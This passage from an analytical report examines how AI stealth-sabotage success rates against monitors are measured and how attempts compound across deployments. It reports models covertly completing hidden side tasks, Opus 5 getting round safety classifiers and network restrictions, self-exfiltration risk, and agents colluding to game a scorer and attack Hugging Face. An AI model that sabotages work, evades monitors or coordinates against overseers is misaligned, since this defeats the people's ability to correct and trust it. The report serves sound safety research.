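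Under the new arrangement, Opus 4.6 also judged transcripts of its own work. Leniency towards itself would have inflated its stealth success rate, so it can't explain why the rate fell. In February, Anthropic had asked several Claude models to grade the safety of transcripts, telling them that some were written by Claude and others by a different company's model. Opus 4.6 favoured the supposed Claude transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. All the transcripts really came from another model, so the experiment did not test whether Opus 4.6 could recognise its own work without being told.

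It is harder to tell how much of the fall came from the monitor. Anthropic says the new monitor was its only change since the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out between the other two, but other things may have changed between the Opus 4.6 card and the Sonnet 4.6 card.

Reasoning length is another candidate. Developers can set a model's budget for extended thinking, and the April results depended strongly on it. At low budgets, all three models attempted the side task about equally often, and Mythos Preview had only a modest advantage. At maximum effort, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 attempted it in more than 90% of runs but mentioned it in their reasoning on nearly every attempt. The monitor flagged these mentions, and the success rate for Opus 4.6 fell to zero.

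In February, by contrast, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning only 26% of the time, down from 74% for Opus 4.5. It did not give a reasoning budget for that figure or for the 18%. If the February runs used shorter reasoning, that would explain some of the difference between the two results. Reasoning length probably also explains why Mythos Preview has two slightly different rates, since the 3.8% applies to transcripts with long reasoning and the 4–5% covers the whole extended-thinking setting.

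### Cut-offs, prompts and the definition of success

The cut-off for suspicion also changed. It was 80 in the original experiments, where the monitor was usually Claude Sonnet 3.6, and 30 in the pilot, where Anthropic used Sonnet 3.7.

The cut-off of 30 may not be as much stricter as it looks, because different monitors may use the scale differently. A score of 30 from one monitor could reflect as much suspicion as a score of 80 from another. The rate of false alarms is a better guide to strictness because it means the same thing for every monitor. Anthropic chose the cut-off of 30 to keep false alarms below 1%. The February monitor used the same cut-off that had previously triggered a review of the company's own coding work with Claude, but Anthropic did not give a number for it. In April, the new monitor flagged about 2% of runs in which the model did only its main task.

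All else being equal, a monitor that raises more false alarms also catches more sabotage. A model that scored 5% against the April monitor might therefore have scored somewhat higher if Anthropic had held that monitor to the pilot's 1% limit on false alarms.

Anthropic also rewrote the prompt for the model under test between the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 results, borrowing some cues from outside research on whether models can obscure their reasoning. Better prompts tend to raise the success rate and better monitors tend to lower it, so a model's rate could stay flat while both improved, or rise or fall if one improved faster.

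By the time of the pilot, Anthropic counted a run as a success if the model completed the side task and stayed below the cut-off. The original rule had also required success at the main task. The newer rule is easier to satisfy because a model can neglect the main task and still succeed, as long as the monitor doesn't flag the neglect. The original 30% ceiling is therefore a poor standard for judging later results, which also involved different monitors.

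### Two models at 4–5%

Opus 5's success rate on SHADE-Arena was roughly 4–5% with its reasoning visible, almost the same as the rate Anthropic had reported for Mythos Preview three months earlier. Yet Anthropic describes Opus 5 as considerably below Mythos Preview.

Both statements can be true if Mythos Preview scored higher when Anthropic measured it for the July comparison than it had in April. A change in the tasks could explain a higher score. The Opus 5 results cover 24 tasks, while the original SHADE-Arena had 17 and Anthropic didn't say how many tasks its April rates covered. "Well below" might also reflect the results with reasoning hidden, not just the 4–5%. The two headline figures alone don't show which explanation is right or that the models are equally capable.

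The choice of tasks can easily produce differences of this size, even when the model's capability hasn't changed. Suppose a model averages 6% across 17 tasks, and the tester adds seven more. If the model never succeeds on the new tasks, its average drops to about 4.3%. If it succeeds half the time on one of them and never on the others, its average rises to 6.3%.

With 24 equally weighted tasks, a model would score 4.2% if it succeeded every time on one task and never on the others, or if it succeeded about once in 24 attempts on every task. Opus 5's rate fits either pattern, but something like the first is more likely because Anthropic observed that stealth successes cluster in a few tasks. A gap of two or three percentage points between models may therefore reflect a difference on only one task.

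In June 2026, between Mythos Preview and Opus 5, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also ran SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench on this generation. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release, some of which hand a user's request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Testers who report a stealth success rate for this generation therefore need to say which form they used, because a test of Fable 5 could partly measure Opus 4.8.

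Anthropic also found Mythos 5's written reasoning somewhat denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret, with more jargon. This complicates comparisons between models when the monitor reads the reasoning, because the same test condition gives the monitor different material to work with.

### The Linux tests

SHADE-Arena mostly simulates office work, and Anthropic has looked for a test closer to how it uses models internally. For Mythos Preview, it adapted part of LinuxBench, a collection of high-stakes software environments that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had built and shared privately. The adapted version, Minimal-LinuxBench, had 1,948 pairs of main and side tasks. Anthropic drew 200 pairs at random and ran Mythos Preview on them without extended thinking, giving the monitor the whole transcript. A few of the 200 failed before the test began.

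Mythos Preview completed the side task in 69 cases, or about 35%. This figure includes side tasks that the monitor noticed, so it is not a stealth success rate. In *Section 4b*, the stealth success rate with one monitor was 11.4%, or about 23 successes in 200, which means that roughly a third of the completed side tasks went undetected. With the other monitor it was 2.7%, or five or six successes, about one in 13 of the completed side tasks. The labels in the summary suggest that only the second monitor reasoned before giving its score.

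The measured rate differed by a factor of four even though the model and the tasks were the same. This is the clearest example of how much the monitor affects the rate, though the figures are second-hand. It also makes the fall in Opus 4.6's SHADE-Arena rate seem less surprising, since Anthropic made the same kind of change to the monitor there.

Anthropic tried three versions of the instructions, with different levels of detail, and got similar results. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not have very significantly stronger stealth capability than Opus 4.6 when neither used extended thinking, and said that the error bars were too large for anything more precise. In the risk update, Anthropic put Mythos Preview slightly above or slightly below Claude Opus, depending on the setting. The two models were also close on SHADE-Arena when they did little reasoning. Mythos Preview's lead there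 appeared with long reasoning, a condition that Anthropic did not report for the Linux test.

Opus 5's rate of below 1% comes from the adapted version of LinuxArena, which may overlap substantially with Minimal-LinuxBench. But the change from 2.7% to below 1% does not indicate a decline in covert ability. Opus 5 completed the hidden task more often than recent Opus models did, so its low stealth rate is due more to detection than to an inability to do the harmful work.

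### Figures that are easy to confuse with these

The same documents also report how often models sabotage work without being told to. In a scenario Anthropic built for its evaluation of Opus 4.6, a model had to write a classifier, a program that sorts material, for a use it was likely to dislike. Opus 4.1 sabotaged the classifier 0.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 never did. These rates measure propensity, whereas Opus 4.6's 18% on SHADE-Arena is its success rate when instructed to attempt sabotage, so the two results do not conflict.

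The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found no instances of research sabotage when it tested an early version of Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. The result is reassuring about how the model tended to behave in the tested scenarios, but it provides almost no information about how often the model would have succeeded at sabotage if it had tried.

Another test in the pilot did measure covert ability, but without reducing it to a stealth success rate. Anthropic told models to do deliberately worse on machine-learning research tasks without a weaker monitor noticing, then compared how far their performance fell with how suspicious they looked. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7, and the difference was within the 95% confidence interval. Most transcripts showed either sabotage obvious enough for the monitor to catch often or genuinely adequate work.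 Reporting the results this way shows how much damage a model did at each level of suspicion without needing a cut-off, but it gives no single number to compare with a threshold.

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges, but this result can't be converted into a success rate either. If the model made 50 attempts at each challenge and one success was enough to solve it, the average success rate could be anywhere from 0.5% (one success in 200 attempts) to 25% (success on every attempt at one challenge). That range covers most of the rates in the table.

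### Models tested side by side

The most useful comparisons are between models that a developer tested on the same version of a test, with the same monitor, and reported in one document. The table has three such groups, from October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026. It lists only Opus 5 for July, so the comparison with other models relies on Anthropic's description.

Opus 4.6 appears in both the February and April results, but its rates don't provide a reliable way to convert the April results to the February scale. Anthropic gave its April rate as a range, and the conversion depends heavily on which figure in that range is used. Its February rate was 18%, so an April rate of 3% would mean multiplying every April result by six, which would turn Mythos Preview's 4–5% into roughly 27%. An April rate of 1% would make the multiplier 18 and Mythos Preview's rate about 80%, and at 0% there is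 no multiplier. The conversion also assumes that a new monitor cuts every model's rate in the same proportion, which is unlikely when models differ so much in what they reveal in their reasoning.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. With reasoning visible, Opus 4.6 did better than previous models in February. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 in April, and in July Opus 5 did better than the earlier Opus models but worse than Mythos Preview. These comparisons suggest that the ability to sabotage covertly under realistic monitoring has increased since late 2025 and is highest in Mythos Preview. The headline rates alone would suggest a peak in February followed by a sharp decline.

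Even this order depends on the condition. Without reasoning, the February ranking put Opus 4.5 first, Sonnet 4.5 second and Opus 4.6 last. Another test of secrecy also produced a different order from SHADE-Arena. Anthropic gave each model a password to protect and had an automated investigator try to extract it, 50 times per model. Opus 4.6 kept the secret best, although no model was very robust over long conversations. In the risk update, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 at a similar, lower level. The results may differ because keeping a password safe involves no hidden work, but Anthropic considers it one of the skills a covert saboteur would need.

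A developer that bases its threshold on an earlier model has to retest that model whenever the test changes. Anthropic did this in April. If it had published only the new result for Mythos Preview, readers comparing it with February's 18% would have seen a large improvement in safety, even though Mythos Preview was the model most capable of covert sabotage that Anthropic had measured. Retesting works only while the developer can still run the old model, and the comparison is most informative when both models get the same reasoning budget and equally careful prompting.

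## One attempt against many: how rare successes add up

A stealth success rate applies to a single attempt, but a company that runs many copies of a model may give it thousands of opportunities. The company therefore needs to know the deployment-level probability, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds across all running copies. This probability can be high even when the stealth success rate is low.

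In the simplest case, every attempt has the same probability p of success and no attempt affects another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected number of successes, meaning the average over many imagined repeats of the same deployment, is Np.

At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand attempts produce one success on average. The chance that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

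| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 37% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.0005% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

Suppose a model makes N independent attempts, each with probability p of success. As long as Np is well below 1, the chance of at least one success is almost equal to Np, so ten times as many attempts means ten times the risk. Once Np reaches 1, the chance is about 63%, and after that it climbs quickly towards certainty.

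The top row uses a success rate of 4.5%, the middle of the 4–5% range that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5 on SHADE-Arena. At that rate, the chance of at least one success passes 50% on the sixteenth attempt. Keeping that chance to 5% over 10,000 attempts would require a rate of about 0.0005%, or one success in 195,000 attempts, which is almost 9,000 times lower.

### How many attempts there could be

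N should count only the occasions in real work when the model would attempt sabotage, not every run, because the stealth success rate assumes that the model is trying. N therefore depends on the model's propensity for sabotage. If the model has no such propensity, N is zero and the success rate does not matter. A model that tried once in every 100,000 runs would make about ten attempts in a million runs, and at a 4.5% success rate it would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least once. If it tried once in every 10,000 runs, the chance would be 99%.

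Deployed models are run often enough for rare behaviour to matter. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a hundred million queries would probably never appear in such a test, but at a billion queries a day it would occur about ten times daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate to compare models. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in how many failures to expect in use.

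When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 in internal use, it saw the model try to get round a safety classifier or a network restriction in less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). That is fewer than 100 cases per million completions, but it could still be dozens.

In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, so they were not covert sabotage. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running attempts to evade oversight. Multiplying the 100 cases by 4.5% to infer four or five hidden successes would also be wrong, because the 4.5% comes from a different activity. The 100 cases show only that behaviour far too rare to appear in a few hundred test runs can still occur regularly in deployment.

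### Pass@k

Researchers who test models on programming and mathematics have a standard measure called pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems in the test. For one problem, it is the formula above with k in place of N. The success rate for single attempts is pass@1. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests use the same idea.

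Testers can estimate pass@k from recorded attempts. If a model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at a problem, there are 120 ways to pick 3 of the 10, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This method needs at least k recorded attempts at each problem (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*), so estimating pass@1,000 from ten attempts per task requires extrapolation.

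Pass@1 is a poor guide to pass@k because the same average success rate can be spread across tasks in very different ways. A model that succeeds 4.5% of the time on every task has a pass@100 of 99%. A model with the same average that succeeds on only a few tasks may have a far lower pass@100.

### Uneven difficulty

Because Opus 5's stealth successes clustered in a few tasks, the simple formula may not fit them. A hypothetical model that succeeds 36% of the time on 3 of 24 tasks and never on the other 21 has an average success rate of 4.5% (3 × 36% / 24). Its chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts depends on how its opportunities arise.

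| Attempts | Retrying one task drawn at random | A fresh random task each time | Choosing only the easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 36% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 59% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% | 89% |
| 10 | 12% | 37% | 99% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

If the model must keep retrying one randomly drawn task, its chance of ever succeeding is at most 12.5%, because it can't do 21 of the 24 tasks. If each attempt uses a new random task, each has a 4.5% chance of success and the simple formula applies exactly. If the model knew which tasks it can do and could wait for one, its first attempt would succeed 36% of the time.

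Real deployment probably resembles the middle column more than the left one, because a deployed model moves from job to job and rarely gets the same opportunity repeatedly. The right-hand column also assumes that the model can recognise a good opportunity, which the average success rate does not measure. Publishing the success rate for each task would at least show how much a model could gain by choosing when to act.

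The calculation can also use a different probability for each attempt. Jones and colleagues multiply together the chances that the individual attempts fail, then subtract the product from 1. If the invented model tried each of the 24 tasks exactly once, the 21 impossible ones would add nothing to the risk. All of it would come from the other three, and the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.64^3, or 74%.

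Anthropic's tests of prompt injection show how far real results can depart from the simple formula. In these tests the model is the target, not the attacker, and an automated attacker makes 200 attempts to trick it in each scenario. The table compares the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked with the share the formula would predict if all scenarios were equally hard. All four rows are for models using extended thinking, without additional safeguards.

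| Model and setting | Share of attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once, as predicted | Scenarios broken at least once, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 67% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 66% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | Over 99.9% | 23 of 40 (58%) |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | Over 99.9% | 7 of 14 (50%) |

The two rows for Opus 5 have nearly the same success rate per attempt, 0.56% in coding and 0.54% in computer use, but the coding successes came from about a third of the scenarios and the computer use successes all came from one. The attacker succeeded on that scenario in about 15 of 200 attempts, or 7.5%, and never succeeded on the other 13. A reader who saw only the per-attempt rates would wrongly conclude that the two settings were equally safe against a persistent attacker.

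The attacker had practised on these scenarios, so its attempts were not independent. But a second test in the same system card, which used a fixed collection of attacks, also showed that repeated attempts made success much more likely. One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula gives a 38% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and Anthropic measured 20%. For Opus 5, the chance rose from 0.2% on one attempt to 2.0% within 15. Both increases were smaller than they would have been if every scenario had been equally hard.

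### What repeated sampling does in practice

The best-known experiments on repeated attempts tested ordinary problem-solving in models that are now old. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent tries at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one try at each and 56% with 250. Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000.

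The second result would trouble a developer who relies on low single-attempt rates, because almost anybody would call a model that succeeds 0.02% of the time incapable. But both models solved far fewer problems than the simple formula predicts. If the problems had all been equally hard, 250 tries at 15.9% would have solved practically all of them, and 10,000 tries at 0.02% would have solved 86%. No model in the Pythia family solved any of the competitive programming problems, even in 10,000 tries, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training had included too little code.

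Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out why the average rises slowly. On any single problem, each extra attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by the same factor, 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially. They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts that testers had used to attack models, and it held in both sets. Across a whole test, though, the shortfall often shrinks only as a power law:

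−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. The left-hand side measures how far the model is from solving every problem, and it is zero when the model solves them all. If b is 0.3, the model has to make ten times as many attempts to halve the left-hand side.

The slow part of the curve comes from problems with tiny but non-zero success rates. A model solves the easy problems within a few tries, and after that the average rises only as fast as the model solves the hardest ones. Llama 3 8B Instruct had no such group of very hard problems. Every harmful prompt eventually worked on it, and its average rose faster than any power law.

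For covert sabotage, it matters a lot whether the tasks on which a model never succeeded are impossible for it or merely very hard. In the invented example, suppose the 21 "impossible" tasks had a success rate of 0.1%. The average would rise only from 4.5% to 4.6%, and a test with 20 attempts per task would probably give much the same results. But the 12.5% ceiling would no longer apply, and a thousand retries of one randomly drawn task would produce at least one success 68% of the time.

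A small test may not include the easiest opportunities for sabotage. To forecast such rare cases, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query produces a bad output, take the ten highest, and extrapolate to the still higher probabilities likely to occur in a larger sample. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error could mean forecasting a 0.5% risk when the true risk is 5%. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, which would be hard to defend for a few dozen artificial sabotage tasks.

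Kazdan and colleagues found that the usual way of extrapolating pass@k, drawing a straight line through the early results on a logarithmic scale, often predicts badly. The early points all come from the same samples, so their errors are not independent, and the power law may appear only after far more attempts than the tester can run. Their alternative method estimates how difficulty varies across the problems and devotes most of the testing budget to the hardest ones. A developer forecasting stealth success over many attempts could likewise concentrate on the tasks where its model has not yet succeeded.

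All of this work on pass@k treats attempts as independent, with a fixed probability of success. Kazdan and colleagues say their method does not cover a model that learns from earlier attempts. If a model starts at a 1% success rate and gains one percentage point with every failure, its chance of succeeding within ten attempts is 43%, compared with 10% if the rate stays at 1%. Isolated test runs can't measure how much a model would improve in this way.

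Repetition may also be more useful to a saboteur than to somebody solving problems, because a successful act of sabotage can do harm without anyone having to pick it out from the failed attempts. With Llama 3 8B Instruct on mathematics, Brown and colleagues saw the share of problems with at least one correct answer rise from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 samples. Over the same range, the best automatic method for choosing the final answer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%, because it could not pick out the correct answer from so many wrong ones.

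### Copies that act together

Copies of one model share training and often instructions, so whatever leads one copy to attempt sabotage, or to succeed at it, may do the same to others. If 1,000 attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. At the opposite extreme, if a single hidden cause makes all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, that chance is only 0.1%. The expected number of successes, Np, is one in both cases because it does not depend on whether the attempts are independent.

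A shared cause therefore makes at least one success less likely but a large number of successes much more likely. The chance of ten or more successes in the thousand attempts is about one in nine million if the attempts are independent, and one in a thousand if they have the shared cause.

Testing each attempt separately will not reveal whether successes are correlated. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues give an example with two steps, each of which succeeds with probability r when tested from a fresh start. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing both is r^2. If one hidden condition decides both, the chance is r. With r at 5%, the chance is 0.25% if the steps are independent and 5% if they share the hidden condition, but separate tests of the two steps would look the same in either case.

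Copies can also coordinate directly, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them began to communicate, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, so its counts are approximate.

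This incident matters here because the agents' decisions to join were plainly not independent. Many of them had the same problem, a task that OpenAI had given them without realising it was impossible, and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They also recruited and directed one another. METR looked at 30 agents chosen at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. The incident was not a test of covert sabotage, and the 700 are not stealth successes, because nobody had assigned the agents a side task to hide from a monitor.

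The 700 agents were more than half of those that communicated, but at most a few per cent of all those OpenAI launched. An estimate based on one agent alone would also have missed what the group could do. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached separately, often because some risked their own tasks to run experiments that gave the others information. Cooperation therefore changed both p in the formula and the independence of the attempts.

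SHADE-Arena tests one agent at a time, so its results provide little evidence about this kind of cooperation. Developers who run many agents side by side would need a separate test, or good evidence that their agents can't communicate, before applying a single-agent rate to the whole group.

### One success or many

How much these probabilities matter depends on the harm. For an irreversible act, such as leaking a secret or destroying the only copy of some data, one success is enough, so 1 − (1 − p)^N is the right measure. Jones and colleagues likewise study the chance of at least one bad output, because even a single failure can be catastrophic in high-stakes settings. A 4.5% success rate offers little reassurance about irreversible acts unless the model makes very few attempts.

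Degrading a research programme may take dozens of successes, because one slightly falsified result among a thousand may make no difference. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes at least 50 successes in 1,000 independent attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the model would average 10 successes and have practically no chance of reaching 50. At 4.5% it would average 45 and reach 50 about a quarter of the time, and at 10% it would almost always reach 50. If the harm needed only one success, the model would be almost certain to cause it within 1,000 attempts at any of these rates.

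A developer that would accept a 5% chance of harm over 1,000 attempts could tolerate a success rate of about 3.9% per attempt if the harm requires 50 successes, but only 0.005% if it requires one. The higher figure depends much more on the attempts being independent, since a shared cause could produce 50 successes together. Nobody knows how many falsified results would mislead a research programme, and a few well-placed ones might be enough.

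Some harms require several different steps in order, so the risk depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare a task in which every failure sends the agent back to the start with one in which it keeps its completed steps. If a task has k steps, each attempt at a step has a small success rate p, and the agent can make B such attempts, its chance of finishing is roughly B × p^k in the first case and (Bp)^k / k! in the second, as long as these values are small (k! is k × (k − 1) × ... × 1).

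Larger values require an exact calculation, and whether failures erase progress can make a large difference. An agent with a 4.5% success rate at each of three steps and 100 attempts has less than a 1% chance of finishing if each failure erases its progress, but an 83% chance if it keeps its progress. This also affects how much a test can reassure a developer. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-step task on which an agent has failed all ten test attempts at each step. From those results, a developer can claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of finishing the task is at most 1% over at least 169 attempts if failures erase progress, but over only 10 if they do not.

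The argument that a model could not carry out a long covert plan because it would need many successes in a row therefore holds only where failures undo earlier work. A change to a shared codebase, for example, may stay in place while later steps fail. The effect of a failure also depends on whether anyone notices it, because one detected attempt can alert the overseers and end the sequence long before N reaches 1,000.

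## Being caught before succeeding

Success is almost certain over a thousand attempts only if the model gets to make all thousand. A failed attempt may leave evidence, and a developer who finds it can restrict the model or stop using it. This is the main reply to the argument from many attempts, and Anthropic relies on it in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. One risk pathway in the update is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside computer. Anthropic doesn't expect a model to get many tries at this, because its monitoring would probably detect a failed one and give the company time to add further barriers.

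### Success first or detection first

An attempt can end in three ways. The model may succeed unnoticed, with probability p. Its overseers may catch it, with probability q, whether or not it has completed the harmful task. Or it may fail unnoticed, in which case it can try again. The attempts stop at the first unnoticed success or the first detection.

Let S be the chance that success comes first. The model either succeeds on the current attempt, with probability p, or gets neither result, with probability 1 − p − q, and is back where it started with the same chance S. Therefore

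S = p + (1 − p − q) × S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + q)

Attempts that end in neither result drop out of the formula because they only postpone the outcome. For example, if p is 4.5% and q is 30%, then 34.5% of attempts end in either success or being caught. The chance of succeeding before being caught is therefore 4.5 / 34.5, or 13%.

Some harms require several separate successes. The model must achieve each one before it is detected, so its chance of achieving k successes is S^k. The table keeps p at 4.5% and varies the chance of detection.

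| Chance of detection per attempt (q) | One success first | Two successes first | Five successes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.8% | 0.2% | About 1 in 4 million |
| 30% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.004% |
| 4.5% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.45% | 91% | 83% | 62% |

A model with a 4.5% success rate would be practically certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts if none were detected. If its overseers catch 30% of attempts, its chance of succeeding before being caught never exceeds 13%, however many opportunities it has. Detection can't reduce that chance below 4.5%, because the first attempt may succeed.

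To keep S at 5% or less, q must be at least 19 times p. Overseers therefore need to catch only 1.9% of attempts if the success rate is 0.1%, but 19% if it is 1% and 85.5% if it is 4.5%. Above a 5% success rate, no detection rate is high enough. A threshold for the stealth success rate alone is incomplete, because whether a given rate is tolerable can depend on the detection rate.

Detection reduces risk much more when the harm requires many successes. In the earlier example, derailing a research programme takes 50 falsified results. Without detection, a model with a 4.5% success rate would have about a one-in-four chance of reaching 50 within 1,000 attempts. If overseers catch just one attempt in 222, its chance of reaching 50 before the first detection is below 1%, even with unlimited attempts. If they catch only one in 2,222, the chance is about 61%, again with unlimited attempts.

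Anthropic makes a similar argument, without the numbers, about a model doing deliberately poor work in many small acts across safety research. Each act could be very simple and might look like an innocent error. But the model would have to do this very often to cause serious damage, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that Mythos Preview could stay covert that reliably, even on simple tasks. Anthropic also expects the chance of detection to rise with the harm, because its researchers pay close attention to the quality of the model's work.

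This argument is persuasive for sabotage that is both frequent and severe. It is less persuasive for acts that nobody can distinguish from honest mistakes, since q could then be so small that a model could achieve even 50 successes. Anthropic seems to accept this, and counts monitoring as only a weak protection on that pathway. It gives more weight to its staff not yet trusting the model's work without checking it.

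### How often tests detect an attempt

Sabotage tests produce a detection rate as well as a stealth success rate, though the second gets most of the attention. For its April update, Anthropic ran the monitor it was then using internally on transcripts of side-task attempts from SHADE-Arena. The monitor flagged 97% of attempts when the tested model used extended thinking and 94% when it did not. On Minimal-LinuxBench, the monitor flagged 93% of the 69 runs in which Mythos Preview completed the side task.

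The monitor can also flag a model that tries the side task and fails. The Mythos Preview system card reports that the monitor flagged a larger share of runs than the share in which the model completed the side task, partly for this reason. This supports the reply to the many-attempts argument, because that reply depends on failures being visible. If q is 90% or more, a long series of attempts is hardly more dangerous than a single one.

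A flag, though, counts as a detection in the formula only if a person sees it, understands it and acts. Anthropic tested the step between the monitor and its researchers by planting five transcripts from an internal exercise among a day's records. Its system brought four of them to the researchers' attention, but five transcripts are too few to give a reliable rate.

Suppose a model completes the side task in 35% of its attempts and the monitor flags 93% of those successful attempts. If people follow up every flag, p is about 2.5%. If they follow up only four in five, p is about 9%. Flags that nobody follows up lower q and raise p, and both changes increase the chance of success before detection.

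### What has to be true for a detection to end the series

The formula treats a detection as final, which is only correct if the response to it is effective. Anthropic says that after finding a serious incident it would expect to reverse the consequences, look for similar actions and reverse those too, add security measures or monitoring, and change how it trains its models. The effort put into an investigation depends on how staff judge the incident. Anthropic expects these investigations to recognise blatant misalignment but is less sure about subtle cases without unambiguous evidence, and it has not evaluated how well the investigations work. The measured rate therefore covers the monitor's part in q but not the part people play afterwards.

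Detection must also come before the harm is irreversible. Much of Anthropic's monitoring is asynchronous, meaning it examines a record of the work after the model has acted. Anthropic calls this "an unsuitable mitigation" for actions that nobody can undo, and for those it relies on measures that block an action before it takes effect. It notes that even one success could have serious consequences if the model managed to start a persistent copy of itself that ran inside the company without safeguards. For self-exfiltration, by contrast, it thinks the potential harm from a success is still low and arguably outweighed by the benefit of catching a model in the act.

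Delayed review has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If ten copies of a model act on the same day and nobody reads the records until the next, all ten attempts take place before anyone can respond. At a 4.5% success rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 37%, the same as with no monitoring. The limit of p / (p + q) applies only when overseers can respond between attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that p and q are the same each time. If a shared cause meant that all five attempts would succeed unnoticed in 4.8% of cases and the first would be caught in the rest, the chance of five successes would be 4.8%, not the one in four million in the table's first row.

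### Would a model try more than once?

When harm is reversible, detection can help undo past harm as well as stop future attempts. Anthropic believes it could reverse most of the harm from targeted undermining of its safety research if it noticed reasonably quickly. It argues that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because one discovery would lead it to search for the others. This works well against a model that tries often. If overseers catch only 5% of attempts, a model has a 0.6% chance of getting 100 attempts past them, compared with a 77% chance of getting five past them.

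It therefore matters whether a model that tried sabotage at all would try repeatedly. Anthropic argues in its April update that it probably would. Many copies of the model work on separate jobs, and for the most common risks, each copy decides roughly independently whether to act on a good opportunity. A model that wanted to act exactly once could only act with some small probability at each opportunity, and could not be sure that the total would be one. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks in which the first success would discourage later ones.

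Suppose there are n good opportunities and the model acts on each with probability a. The chance that it acts exactly once is

n × a × (1 − a)^(n − 1)

The chance of acting exactly once is largest when a is 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1). This is 44% with three opportunities, 39% with ten and 37% with a hundred, and it approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as n grows. So with many opportunities, even a model that chose the best possible rate would have a 63% chance of acting either never or at least twice.

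Anthropic's footnote on this calculation gives (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1) as the chance of acting never or at least twice, but that is the chance of acting exactly once. The correct expression is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1). The footnote's percentages are correct: the chance approaches 63% as n grows and is more than 55% for three opportunities.

A larger problem is that the calculation doesn't match the conclusion. Anthropic writes that the model would probably act multiple times "if it tried it at least once", but the 63% includes the cases where it never tries. The table lists those cases separately, for a large number of opportunities.

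| Average number of attempts (n × a) | Never acts | Acts exactly once | Acts at least twice | Exactly once, given that it acts at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 72% | 24% | 4% | 84% |
| 1 (the rate that makes exactly one attempt most likely) | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 16% |

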